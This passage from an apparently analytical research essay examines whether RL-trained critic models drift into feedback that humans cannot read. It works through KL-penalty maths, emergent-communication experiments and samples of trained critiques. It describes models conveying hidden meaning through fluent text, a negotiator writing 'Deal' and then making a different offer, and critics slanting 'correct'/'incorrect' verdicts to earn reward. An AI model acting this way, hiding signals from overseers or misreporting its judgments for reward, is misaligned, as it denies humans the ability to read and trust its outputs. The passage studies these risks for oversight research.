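The noisy strings carried a good deal of information, much more than shuffled words did. But plain language carried even more, particularly when the questions required reasoning over several connected facts. This is the best evidence against premise 3, because a useful critique usually has to convey facts too, such as which line is wrong and why.

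The reply is that the search rewarded strings for being translatable rather than for leading to the best answers, so it did not select for strings that outperform plain language. One of the two models used in the search did slightly better with the noisy strings on the simple questions (93%, versus 89% for plain language). The other did worse, and both did much worse on mathematics.

Premise 3 therefore has good support for text that steers a model but little for text that informs it. Critiques vary in which they do. In Akyürek and colleagues' alphabetizing task, a fixed request to improve the answer helped almost as much as the trained critic, so most of the benefit came from steering. The prompt experiments are a fair guide to such cases. They give less reason to expect driven drift when the receiver improves because it learns something about its mistake.

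### Transfer between models

Unreadable text shaped by one model often works on others, so researchers can't rely on giving critiques to a different receiver to detect drift. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 evil twins found with Vicuna-7B to other models, and GPT-4 rated how well each response answered the original prompt. Vicuna-7B's own responses got the top rating 71 times, Gemini Pro's 75, GPT-4's 62 and Claude 3 Haiku's 36.

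Deng and colleagues' gibberish prompts also transferred, even between models with quite different designs. The two studies got opposite results on model size. In one, prompts from small models worked well on larger models, but prompts from larger models often didn't work well on small ones. The other found the opposite pattern, so there is no simple rule for predicting which models an unreadable prompt will work on.

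Readable prompts don't transfer reliably either. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) optimized prompts for eight models on chess puzzles. The prompts contained ordinary instructions and worked examples. The researchers tested the best prompt from each of seven models, unchanged, on the other seven models, which gave 49 pairs. Average accuracy rose in 31 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in 2. The most portable prompt came from Jev 1.13, a model that chooses from a list of legal moves instead of writing text. The prompt from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but made most of the others worse.

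| | Worked on other models | Often failed on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Readable prompt | Jev 1.13's chess prompt improved all seven | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's chess prompt made five of seven worse |
| Unreadable prompt | Evil twins got the top rating 75 times in 100 on Gemini Pro | The same prompts got the lowest rating 59 times in 100 on Claude 3 Haiku |

Because there are examples in all four cells, transfer to a new receiver can't test whether feedback is readable. CTRL's critic trained with one receiver but also raised the success of another, GPT-4o, on CodeContests from 20.61% to 23.03%. This is good evidence that its critiques don't depend on the peculiarities of a single model. But people may still be unable to use them, because models that learn from similar text may share responses that people lack. Likewise, a critic whose feedback fails with a new receiver hasn't necessarily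 drifted.

### How far a KL penalty lets the critic go

A KL penalty is the most direct answer to premise 5. How much protection it gives depends on β, and the mathematics is simple enough to work through. Fix one problem and one attempt, and let r(c) be the average score of the receiver's revisions after critique c. Training looks for probabilities P(c) that add up to 1 and maximize

J = Σ_c P(c) · r(c) − β · Σ_c P(c) · log [ P(c) / P_reference(c) ]

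To enforce the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, add the term λ(Σ_c P(c) − 1), where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(c) is zero:

r(c) − β [ log P(c) − log P_reference(c) + 1 ] + λ = 0

Solving for P(c) gives

P_best(c) = P_reference(c) · exp( r(c) / β ) / Z

where Z is the sum of P_reference(c) · exp( r(c) / β ) over all critiques. This is the rule behind RCO's best critic, with the reward in place of utility. *Learning When to Think* (2026) gives the derivation in this form. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that there is no other maximum, by rewriting the objective as β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between P and P_best. That divergence is zero only when the two are identical. The formula is much older than critics: according to *Exponential families from a single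 KL identity* (2026), physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered results that control theorists had published by 2007.

The constant Z cancels when one compares two critiques. For an unreadable critique u and a plain one p,

P_best(u) / P_best(p) = [ P_reference(u) / P_reference(p) ] · exp( [ r(u) − r(p) ] / β )

Suppose the reference model writes u once for every million times it writes p, and u raises the receiver's chance of success by 0.2, say from 50% to 70%.

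| β | Factor exp(0.2 / β) | Odds of u to p at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 55 | about 1 to 18,000 |
| 0.02 | about 22,000 | about 1 to 45 |
| 0.01 | about 4.9 × 10⁸ | about 485 to 1 |

Lowering β fivefold, from 0.05 to 0.01, takes the critic from almost never writing the unreadable critique u to writing almost nothing else. The odds are even at a β of about 0.0145.

Comparing the penalty with the gain gives the same result. A critic that always wrote u would have a KL total of about ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, so its penalty would be 13.8β. At β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.69, far more than the 0.2 the critic would gain, but at β = 0.01 it is only 0.14. CTRL uses a β of 0.001, which makes the penalty about 0.014, so an advantage of 1.4 percentage points would be enough to offset odds of a million to one against u. CTRL doesn't follow the formula exactly, because GRPO divides the scores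 by their spread within each group. With pass-or-fail scores, this at least doubles the differences between critiques, so the penalty matters even less.

If u and p earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and their odds stay the same as in the reference model. Even a small penalty therefore prevents passive drift between equally good critiques at the optimum, so any passive drift would have to come from the noise and limited length of real training. Driven drift is harder to prevent because the penalty must be large enough to offset the gain in reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical study of reinforcement learning with unreliable rewards, reaches a similar conclusion about bad outputs in general. Any positive β keeps their total probability below 1, but that probability can get arbitrarily close to 1 as β shrinks.

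### Leaps and gradual paths

The formula describes an end point that training may never reach. Reinforcement learning can reward only the critiques that the critic writes, which makes very rare ones hard to learn. With four attempts at each problem and two passes through the data, CTRL's critic writes about 1.2 million critiques. A style of critique that appears once per million critiques would turn up about once in the whole run, with a 30% chance of never appearing. Even if its one appearance led to a success, a single update would hardly make it common. The critic is therefore unlikely to switch directly from plain language to an effective private signal, even at a β for which the signal would dominate the optimum.

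Training can follow a gradual path much more easily. Suppose that six small changes separate p from u. Each new version appears once for every ten critiques of the version before it, and each change raises the receiver's chance of success by one-thirtieth. Together, the six steps give the same million-to-one odds and the same total advantage of 0.2, but the next version now appears in about half of all groups of eight critiques, so training can often reward it. At β = 0.01, the optimum multiplies the odds at each step by about 28, from 1 to 10 up to 2.8 to 1, and the critic keeps moving. At β = 0.05, it multiplies them by only about 2, and the older version stays in the majority.

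The penalty always measures the distance from the original reference model, so drifting gradually doesn't reduce it. Small steps only make it possible for training to reach fully garbled critiques, and each step has to raise the reward by more than it raises the penalty. If a half-garbled critique confuses the receiver, training will push the critic back toward plain language, however well a fully garbled one might have worked.

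Prompt searches suggest that a series of small changes can lead to better prompts, but that different series end at different prompts. Wang and colleagues improved prompts by deleting one token at a time, and runs that tried deletions in a different order ended with different prompts and different accuracy. Accepting slightly worse prompts along the way helped the search escape dead ends. Sampling prompts at random worked poorly, and did relatively worse as the task got harder. In 90% of comparisons in Melamed and colleagues' experiments on evil twins, the search for a garbled prompt produced a better match when it started from GPT-4's readable prompt than when it started from arbitrary tokens.

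One objection to premise 4 is that prompts stay readable when a capable language model writes them. In *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer*, Ye, Axmed and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 inspect a model's mistakes and propose better instructions. Their best prompt for arithmetic word problems was in ordinary English and reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 86.0% for "Let's think step by step." A critic is also a capable language model, so perhaps it would also look for improvements within readable language.

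The analogy holds only at the start of training. GPT-4's weights never changed in these experiments, so although it was shown which prompts had failed, success didn't change how it tended to write. The search also had just three rounds, with at most 16 new prompts in each. Reinforcement learning updates the model's weights, and it does so over far more samples.

A prompt from the same study also shows that fluent text can score well and still be wrong. The task was addition in base 8, but the instructions didn't mention the base. GPT-4 inferred a rule from examples: add 2 to the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 50, and otherwise add 22. This rule gives the right answers for 5 + 6 and 75 + 7, but it makes 1 + 1 equal 4. Ye and colleagues see a risk of "shortcut learning" in such rules. The rule is easy to read, but a person who believed it would misunderstand the task.

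### Other restraints on the critic

Taken literally, premise 5 is false of most critics. CTRL, for example, has a supervised stage, a fixed template for critiques and a limit on the size of each update, and its training ends after two passes through the data. The critic's instructions also forbid it from giving a direct solution. The argument therefore needs a weaker premise, that these measures don't constrain the critic enough to prevent drift.

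There is something to be said for the weaker version. The supervised examples give the critic a readable starting point, but reinforcement learning then rewards whatever works. The template fixes the headings and leaves the text beneath them open. Limits on updates and on the length of training slow drift down without turning it back, and a designer who wants better revisions has a reason to train for longer. (A cost on length, which some systems add, would favour terse critiques directly.)

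Stronger restraints can also reduce performance. When Melamed and colleagues added a penalty for disfluent text to their search, the prompts contained fewer strange tokens, but the search without the penalty gave a closer match in 70% of comparisons. A designer who chooses β only by how often the receiver succeeds may therefore choose a small value.

Freezing the receiver may be the most effective restraint on drift. A frozen receiver never learns what a new signal means, so the critic can exploit only the receiver's existing responses. The experiments with prompts show that some of those responses are to unreadable text, but their number is limited, and an arbitrary code such as "vex 7 7 oblong" will normally have no effect. Co-training removes this limit because the receiver can learn to act on a signal that meant nothing to it at first.

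## Drift in form, in meaning and in shared assumptions

Researchers saw language drift under co-training years before they trained critics this way. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) taught small models to negotiate in English over books, hats and balls. Each side had hidden values for the items and scored points for the ones it got. The models first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people, then practiced against a copy of themselves with reinforcement learning. When both copies kept learning, their messages diverged from human language. Lewis and colleagues therefore froze one copy and followed every four reinforcement-learning updates with an update on the human conversations.

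They mention the divergence only in passing and don't measure it. With the two safeguards in place, the trained model's English held up fairly well, and its perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. But the model also learned tactics that worked much better on its frozen partner than on people. Its average score rose from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10 against the frozen partner but fell from 4.7 to 4.3 against people, who more often walked away without a deal.

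In some messages, the model wrote "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a different offer, a habit especially relevant to critics. Lewis and colleagues suspect that the model had picked up a pattern in the human conversations, where partners rarely kept negotiating after such an opening. The words were ordinary English but no longer signaled agreement, which frustrated people. Freezing the partner had stopped the two models from inventing a language together, but the model still used English words in a new way.

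### French to English to German

Measuring drift requires knowing what a message should have been. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, made this possible by linking two small translation models. A sender translated French captions into English, and a receiver translated the sender's English into German. The receiver never saw the French, so its only information about a caption came from the English.

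Both models started with ordinary translation training on transcripts of TED talks. Lee and colleagues then trained them together on captions for about 30,000 images, each with a French, an English and a German version. The receiver learned to produce the correct German from whatever English it got. The sender learned by reinforcement, and its reward was

R = log P_receiver( correct German | sender's English )

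The human-written English captions played no part in this training. They served only to check what was happening to the sender's English.

That check used BLEU, a standard score for translations that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human reference:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the translation's single words that also occur in the reference, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four words, counted over the whole test set. The brevity penalty lowers the score of translations that are too short, and researchers usually multiply the result by 100. For the reference caption "a child sitting on a rock formation", a sender wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken" after joint training. Four of its eight words match, since a repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in the reference. Two of its seven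 pairs also match, but none of the longer sequences do.

| Training on the captions | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Receiver only, sender frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, rewarded only on the German | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, plus a reward for matching the image | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, plus a reward for fluent English | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| Both, plus both extra rewards | 24.75 | 28.08 |

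With the German as the only goal, German BLEU rose by about 8 points and English BLEU fell by about 15. BLEU also penalizes good paraphrases, but the examples leave little doubt that the English got worse. For an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the sender wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", followed by five more repetitions of "table". The receiver's German nevertheless mentioned an old man. (Lee and colleagues had to cap the length of messages because the sender tended to repeat words indefinitely.)

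Most of the improvement in German did not depend on the English getting worse. In the table, about 6 of the 8 points came from the receiver learning about captions while the sender's English stayed unchanged, and letting the English drift added only 2 more. The extra rewards then improved both the English and the German, and the fluency reward did so even when it came from a language model trained on encyclopedia articles rather than captions. The drifted English was therefore not an especially effective code, and training had moved away from ordinary language even though more ordinary language would have received a higher reward.

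In this experiment, the designer could have improved both readability and results, so drift does not always force a choice between readable feedback and good revisions. But a training signal based only on the German did not reveal the problem, because the German was improving.

### Fluent English that says the wrong thing

Lee and colleagues distinguish a loss of syntax from a loss of meaning. The loss of syntax, or structural drift, occurs when messages stop being fluent, grammatical language. Suppose a program should average the last k readings in a list of n, with positions numbered from 0. Its loop should start at n − k, but it starts at n − k + 1 and misses a reading. A critique that had drifted structurally might be "loop loop start early early one". A programmer could perhaps guess what it meant, with some effort.

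In semantic drift, words keep their form but stop meaning what people take them to mean. A critic might write "The variable names are unclear", and the receiver might respond by starting the loop one position earlier. This is arguably worse for an overseer than garbled feedback, because the comment reads normally and would lead a programmer to rename variables.

In the translation experiment, one sender used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 development captions whose English reference contained "child". Nothing in the training data linked the two words, so the new meaning must have arisen during joint training.

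The fluency reward discourages structural drift. A separate language model, trained on ordinary English, scores each message, and the sender receives a higher reward for messages to which this model assigns a higher probability. The reward does not measure whether the message fits the caption. Lee and colleagues give the invented example of "democracy is a political system", which is good English but does not convey the intended message, "2 elephants and 1 lion".

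Their image reward addresses this gap. Every caption belongs to a photograph, and a model that matches images with captions scores how well the English message fits the right photograph. With both additions, the sender's reward becomes

R = log P_receiver( German | English ) + β_LM · log P_LM( English ) + β_G · log P_G( image | English )

where the two β values set the weight of each addition. The effect shows up clearly in individual kinds of words. The next table gives the share of cases in which the sender used the reference's exact word when translating TED talks.

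| Reward | "to" | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German only | 22% | 38% | 17% | 32% |
| German and fluency | 55% | 39% | 18% | 21% |
| German, fluency and images | 62% | 43% | 26% | 33% |

The fluency reward brought back grammatical words such as "to", but it hardly helped with nouns and verbs, and adjectives became less accurate. The caption about the old man became nearly grammatical, but the black jacket was just "a jacket" until the image reward was added. Lee and colleagues saw some cases like "punk" with the fluency reward alone, but none with both extra rewards. The sender without the image reward wrote slightly more probable English than the sender with it, but its messages were further from the reference captions, so fluency scores can rise while meaning gets worse.

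*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes other experiments with the same weakness. One used a language model's statistics to keep agents' messages fluent and grammatical, but nothing stopped the agents from using "dogs" to refer to cats. In another, agents invented their own signals for telling photographs apart, then told images of random noise apart nearly as well. The signals had worked for photographs of about 500 kinds of object, but they evidently didn't name those objects.

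For a critic, the closest thing to the photograph is the program. Testing the revised program doesn't show whether the critique is true of the original code, so a person or another model would have to check that. Kim and colleagues' TAIScore does something like this when its judge rates whether a critique names a real weakness.

### Guessing pictures with people

Unlike Lee and colleagues, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) asked people to use drifted English, through a guessing game in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. A speaker model and a listener see the same two cartoon scenes of children playing outdoors, but only the speaker knows which scene is the target. The speaker writes a description and the listener picks a scene. The speaker earns a reward of 1 if the choice is correct and −1 if it is wrong.

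The speaker usually started as a captioner, a model trained on human-written captions to describe single scenes. Its listener was either joint, learning along with the speaker, or fixed. The fixed listener had learned beforehand from human captions that distinguish the target well, and did not change while the speaker trained. Each speaker then also played with people, who made 400 choices per speaker. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time.

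| Speaker | Success with its joint listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Invented code, no human language | 98% | 50% |
| Captioner, no training in the game | 77% | 78% |
| Captioner trained in the game, no KL penalty | 82% | 62% |
| Captioner trained in the game, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Reranking speaker | 83% | 86% |

The invented code was the most successful with the joint listener but useless to people. Training the captioner in the game had a similar but milder effect. Its success with the joint listener rose by a few points, while people did much worse with it than before. The same pattern defines drift in a critic, where the captioner corresponds to the untrained critic.

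Lazaridou and colleagues used this experiment to separate three kinds of drift, and they proposed a measure for each. The kind they added is pragmatic drift, in which messages keep their literal meaning but the sender and receiver share inferences that a human reader does not make. In the example of the faulty average, a pragmatically drifted critique might be the true statement "The loop starts at n − k + 1." If the critic mentions a starting position only when it is one too high, the receiver can learn to lower it, while a programmer sees only a description of the code.

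| Drift | Example critique | Measure in the picture game |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | "loop loop start early early one" | Log probability of the message under a language model that doesn't see the picture |
| Semantic | "The variable names are unclear." | Log probability of the message under a captioner that sees the target picture |
| Pragmatic | "The loop starts at n − k + 1." | The listener model's success minus people's success |

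The first two measures run automatically. On the structural measure, the untrained captioner averaged −8.6 and the version trained without a KL penalty averaged −442, because it had begun to repeat words, as in "it is camping camping". With the penalty, the average was −11.8. The semantic measure showed the same pattern, with averages of −7.7, −280 and −10.8. This measure can't fully separate meaning from form, because a garbled message is improbable whichever picture goes with it. Lazaridou and colleagues also counted how many words a message shared with the target's human captions, which is possible only when such captions exist.

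Measuring pragmatic drift requires human listeners, and the measure is only a rough proxy because the gap between people and the joint listener includes any trouble people have with garbled or false messages. A weak listener model can also hide drift. When the speaker passed on a random human caption, people did better than the joint listener (81%, compared with 74%), so a gap of zero may already indicate deterioration.

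The KL penalty removed most of the structural drift but raised human success only from 62% to 69%, well below the 78% that people reached with the untrained captioner. Judging by the messages alone would have overstated how much of the problem the penalty solved.

### A frozen listener and a frozen captioner

Training with the fixed listener helped some speakers. When the captioner was retrained with the KL penalty, people scored 75%, up from 69% after training with the joint listener. But people had scored 77% to 78% before any training in the game, so even combining the fixed listener with a KL penalty brought them no benefit, though the small decline could be chance. The fixed listener's own score rose from 73–77% before training in the game to 81% after it. The fixed listener did not help another speaker, which learned captioning and the game at the same time. People scored 68% with that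 speaker, compared with 71% after training with the joint listener.

The fixed listener was still a useful stand-in for people. Its choices predicted human success far better than the joint listener's did, presumably because it had learned from human captions and couldn't adapt to the speaker. But speakers learned to do better with it than with people, by up to 12 points in these tests.

The reranking speaker takes a different approach. It freezes the captioner, draws 20 captions of the target from it, and trains only a small additional model to pick one. In the version that people understood best, each caption's score is

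score(caption) = P( target | caption, both pictures ) × P_captioner( caption | target )

The first factor is the speaker's estimate, learned from the game's rewards, of whether a listener would choose correctly. The second is the frozen captioner's probability for the caption. People reached 86% accuracy with this speaker, significantly higher than with the plain captioner and higher than the 81% with random human-written captions.

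This method limits drift partly because picking one of 20 samples can make a message at most 20 times as likely as it was before. A garbled message that the captioner writes once in a million attempts could become at most a one-in-50,000 event, however much it is rewarded. A critic could work the same way, with a frozen model proposing 20 critiques and a small trained model choosing among them. However, it could never learn to write a good critique that the frozen model wouldn't propose.

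The comparison somewhat favors reranking. The reranking speaker had both pictures as input when choosing a caption, while the retrained captioner had only the target, and information about the other picture could reach it only indirectly through the reward. Some of reranking's advantage with people surely comes from this extra input, not from keeping the speaker's language frozen.

### "Mike has a hat"

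Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether pragmatic drift could happen without any other kind. They let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. They then varied how much of the two models they trained during the game.

| What learned, besides the listener's basic components | Joint listener | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
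| The model that picks captions | 88% | 92% | −4 points |
| Also the speaker's image network | 92% | 90% | +2 points |
| Also the listener's image network | 96% | 88% | +8 points |

When the models could adapt more to each other, the joint listener was better at picking the right picture from the captions, and people were worse. In one game the speaker chose "Mike has a hat" when it was true of both pictures. People could only guess, but the listener picked the right one. The two models must have given the sentence an extra meaning, which Lazaridou and colleagues suggest might have been a yellow hat or a difference in pixel brightness.

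The human decline of four points isn't conclusive. If each percentage rests on 400 choices, as in the main experiment, the decline is a little under twice its standard error. The listener's gain of eight points is harder to attribute to chance, since the test had 1,000 pairs of pictures. The experiment shows most convincingly that two models can convey extra information through true, fluent, human-written sentences. The evidence that people lose anything in the process is weaker.

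Shared assumptions also aren't inherently harmful, and people form them all the time. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a speaker model with 12 billion weights on simulated games with recurring pictures. Of four descriptions of a picture, training favored the shortest one that a listener model understood. When the speaker then played with people, its messages became up to 41% shorter during a game, while its success rose by about 15%. People could follow because they had taken part in the earlier rounds. Similarly, a programmer who had read a critic's last critique would understand "same slip as last time".

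The problem in Lazaridou and colleagues' game arose because the models developed their shared assumptions during training, when no person was present. An overseer who reads a single critique from a finished system has also missed the training in which its assumptions formed.

Few other studies have checked drift with human readers. *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) reports that most of this research relied on automatic scores such as BLEU. One example is the work on seeded iterated learning, which counters drift by training successive generations of agents on earlier ones' messages. The method improved BLEU but had no human evaluation. Such scores can detect the "punk" problem but would miss "Mike has a hat".

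### What carries over to a large critic

All the models in the translation and picture experiments were tiny by current standards, and the captioner had a vocabulary of just 2,685 words. A critic built on a large language model starts with a far better command of language, and so does its receiver, which makes structural drift less likely. Dropping "to" or repeating "table" may do little harm when the receiver is a small network that mostly matches words. A large receiver can use a complete explanation, and it usually loses information when the language breaks down, as Duan and colleagues showed with noisy passages.

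A strong command of language doesn't rule out drift, though. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied the reasoning that models write before they answer. They trained three language models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights on school mathematics, either by reinforcement learning on correct answers alone or by imitation of written solutions. Three other models then read the first part of each piece of reasoning and tried to guess the answer it led to.

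For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation, but for Qwen there was practically no difference. Sullivan and Koller explain this by how much each model had to learn. Qwen already produced a correct answer somewhere in its output about 61% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised its accuracy to 79%, largely by teaching it to stop after answering. Llama went from 8% to 23% and Gemma from 3% to 12%, so they had to find new ways of working. Separate runs of Llama or Gemma also had more trouble reading each other's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after imitation, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction.

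If the explanation is right, a critic should drift more when it has to learn to diagnose errors it couldn't diagnose before than when it only has to report errors it can already diagnose. This prediction is plausible but not yet well supported, because it rests on three small models, only one of which behaved differently. The comparison was also with imitation of good solutions, not with the same model before training, so part of the difference may come from imitation making the reasoning clearer. And a model that reads its own reasoning is in effect co-trained with itself, because every update changes both how it writes the reasoning and how it reads it.

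This last point also limits what Sullivan and Koller's proof implies for critics. They prove that a reward for correct answers permits unlimited drift. In the proof, a model writes the least human-like reasoning possible and then gives the right answer anyway. A model can learn to do that when training shapes both the reasoning and the answer, but a critic with a frozen receiver can't, because it has no control over what the receiver does with a bizarre critique.

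They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reachable reward, which sounds like bad news for readable feedback. But their definition of drift is

drift = the average over prompts of KL( human language ‖ model )

and this is infinite as soon as the model never writes something that a person might write. A critic that always gave the same clear explanation of a bug would have infinite drift by this definition. So the theorem doesn't show that the best critiques are hard to read. Sullivan and Koller themselves note that the required change can lie entirely in the answers, though they argue that this still counts as drift, because reasoning that now leads to a different answer has changed its meaning. The evidence on the practical cost of restraints is mixed. They cite the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, who found that a penalty on mixing languages made its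 reasoning more readable but hurt performance, while in Lee and colleagues' experiment the restraints improved it.

A critic's KL penalty should limit drift in form much more than drift in meaning. At a β of 0.01, as calculated earlier, a garbled critique that the reference model writes once in a million attempts has to raise the receiver's success by about 14 percentage points to offset the penalty. If the reference model writes "The variable names are unclear" once in 50 attempts, that critique has to add only about 4 points. A true but cryptic remark such as "The loop starts at n − k + 1" could need an even smaller gain, since an ordinary critic might often write it as part of a longer explanation.

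A frozen receiver won't learn that a complaint about variable names means an error in the loop, but the critic can still exploit how the receiver already interprets critiques. If the receiver tends to change any number that a critique mentions, "The loop starts at n − k + 1" may be enough to prompt a correction. Within 4,086 simulated conversations, Lewis and colleagues' negotiator learned to exploit its frozen partner's response to "Deal". CTRL's critic writes about 1.2 million critiques, which gives it roughly 300 times as many chances to find something similar.

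These differences suggest that a large critic with a frozen receiver and a KL penalty is unlikely to write "table table table". Semantic and especially pragmatic drift are harder to rule out, because neither restraint depends on what a person would understand. This is an inference from much smaller systems. Co-training the critic and receiver would make both semantic and pragmatic drift more likely.

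Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* that when models train together, a message's effect depends on the internal state it produces in the model that reads it, and that training rewards the whole chain from one model's state through the message to the other model's state. Messages could then stay grammatical while what they mean to the models depends on states that people can't recover from the text. In the extreme case, these states might represent distinctions people have no concept for.

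Pierucci and colleagues argue for this but present no experiment in which it happens. The weaker version of the claim is hard to dispute, because every message affects a model through its internal state. The stronger version, which is the one that matters for critics, is that the state carries something important that the words don't convey to people. "Mike has a hat" is a small example. Lazaridou and colleagues had the pictures, the sentence and both models, but could still only guess what the sentence had conveyed to the listener.

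## What trained critics have been seen to write

The published critiques from trained critics are in ordinary language. None is a cipher or a string of repeated nouns, and several are clearer than what the same critic wrote before reinforcement learning. But the samples are small, and most experiments scored critics mainly by the receiver's success. The clearest distortion so far is in the critics' verdicts, which can lean in whichever direction earns more reward.

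### Mostly readable English

In 2023, Akyürek and colleagues raised the question of drift in a trained critic. Their critic had 770 million weights and advised GPT-3, a model more than 200 times as large, on alphabetizing words, planning everyday activities and summarizing passages. The critic's reward depended on how closely GPT-3's revision matched a reference answer. For plans and summaries, the reward measured the words they shared, and for alphabetized lists, it measured the number of word changes between them. After training, the researchers saw "minimal sign of semantic drift" and found most critiques intelligible. They guessed that GPT-3 responds best to natural language, and suggested that future work measure drift.

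Akyürek's team looked only at fluency and naturalness, so they were checking for what Lazaridou and colleagues call structural drift. They read the critiques but took no measurements over the course of training. Close to 100% of the critiques of lists and plans were grammatical. Critiques of summaries often repeated themselves or demanded improvement in general terms, as in "The answer is wrong, it is wrong and should be fixed."

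Anybody can read that remark, but they learn almost nothing from it. Reinforcement learning may not be the cause, since the critic was already repeating itself before that training. After supervised training alone, it commented on a shopping plan: "You can't pay for groceries if you don't pay for the groceries." After reinforcement learning, it pointed out that the shopper in the same plan paid for items before going to the store. The paper prints nine such pairs with the researchers' notes. By those notes, the supervised critic found one real error, and most of the critiques written after reinforcement learning were better. Nine selected examples can't show how common the improvement was, but they are some evidence against drift.

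Akyürek and colleagues write that they used no explicit restraint against drift. In practice, several of their settings held the critic back:

- The reward included a KL penalty, with a coefficient that started at 0.01 for plans and summaries and at 0.00001 for lists.
- Reinforcement learning used a learning rate 10 to 100 times smaller than supervised training did.
- A critique of a plan had to have at least 15 tokens and one of a summary at least 20, so the critic couldn't shrink its feedback to a brief signal.
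- For lists, the critic had first learned from 40,000 examples built on six sentence patterns, such as "The word mug is missing."

The experiment therefore doesn't reveal what an unrestrained critic would write. Nor did it test the guess about GPT-3, because nobody gave GPT-3 garbled critiques for comparison. The guess does have some indirect support. Reference critiques in plain language led to better revisions than the trained critic's on all three tasks, so the critic hadn't found anything that worked better than a good plain critique. (The reference critiques also had the advantage of being right about the errors.)

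A fluent critique can misdescribe the answer. One of the three sample critiques that Xie and colleagues published from CTRL's critic concerns a program that should count the substrings (runs of consecutive characters) of a binary string that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The program correctly counts the substrings that meet each condition and then adds the two totals, so it counts a substring twice if it meets both. The critique mentions this overlap, but it also falsely claims that the program fails to consider every possible substring, and it recommends checking all of them one by one. A receiving model or a programmer who followed this advice would get a correct but slower program, and the programmer would also come away with a mistaken idea of what was wrong with the original.

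On LiveCodeBench, the set of programming problems that this example comes from, 16.61% of programs revised with CTRL's critiques ran out of time, compared with 10.54% of first attempts and 8.93% of programs revised with GPT-4o's critiques. CTRL's critiques still led to the most passing programs. Xie and colleagues attribute the timeouts to more comprehensive solutions. Another possibility is that the critic learned to recommend simple, exhaustive methods, which pass many tests without requiring an understanding of the original mistake.

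Some of CTRL's feedback may also amount to a request to start over, which is readable and sometimes useful but teaches a person little. For programs that failed every test, the supervised examples were written using hints to start over. Programs revised with CTRL's critiques were also less similar to the originals than programs revised with the untrained model's critiques (an average of 0.313 compared with 0.482, on a scale from 0 to 1). This comparison doesn't separate the effects of supervised training and reinforcement learning, so it can't establish that the refinement reward caused the drop in similarity.

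In the largest check of critique quality, Xi and colleagues randomly chose 600 of their final critic's critiques that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and had GPT-4o grade them with the correct solutions at hand. The verdict was right in 96.2% of them, and GPT-4o rated 93.3% as high quality, so at most about 40 of the 600 could have been worthless to a reader like GPT-4o. Sampling only successful critiques is a sensible way to look for private signals, because a signal that works will be among the successes, though it would be a poor way to estimate average quality.

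That is evidence against drift in this critic, but GPT-4o is also a model and might follow a critique that people can't. The critic also earned part of its reward for correct verdicts, so it doesn't represent critics trained on revisions alone.

### Verdicts that lean

Critics trained on revisions alone did worse. Even with a KL penalty, the refinement rewards that Xi and colleagues compared made critics too conservative or, with the weighted reward, too aggressive, and each critic got worse at recognizing one kind of attempt.

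One explanation is that the critic had come to use its verdict to influence what the receiver did rather than to report on the answer. The receiver in these experiments had been trained to follow critiques faithfully, so in practice it would leave an answer alone if the critic called it "correct". A simple model can predict which critique would then earn the critic the most reward.

Let p be the probability that an attempt is right, as far as the critic can tell. If the critic writes "correct", the receiver keeps the answer, which is right with probability p. If the critic writes "incorrect", the receiver changes the answer. Suppose that it repairs a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability s. The revision is then right with probability

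p(1 − s) + (1 − p)f

Writing "correct" earns more when p is greater than this, which simplifies to

p > f / (f + s)

An honest critic would write "correct" when p is above one half. The two rules agree only if the receiver is as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The table compares them for a receiver that repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 50% of right ones. The last reward is weighted and gives 1 for repairing a wrong answer and 0.2 for keeping a right one.

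| What the critic's reward depends on | Write "correct" when p is above | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the verdict is true | 1/2 | 50% |
| Correctness of the revision, or change in correctness | f / (f + s) | 29% |
| Weighted correction | f / (f + 0.2s) | 67% |

With the first refinement reward, the critic should call an attempt correct even if it assigns a 65% probability that the attempt is wrong. With the weighted reward, it should call an attempt incorrect even if it assigns a 60% probability that the attempt is right. The model therefore predicts a conservative critic under the first reward and an aggressive one under the weighted reward, as the experiments found.

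Receivers do sometimes spoil right answers much more readily than they repair wrong ones. On CodeContests, the CTRL critic that had only had supervised training led the receiver to spoil 38% of its right programs and repair 4% of its wrong ones. (The test set has far more wrong programs than right ones, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.)

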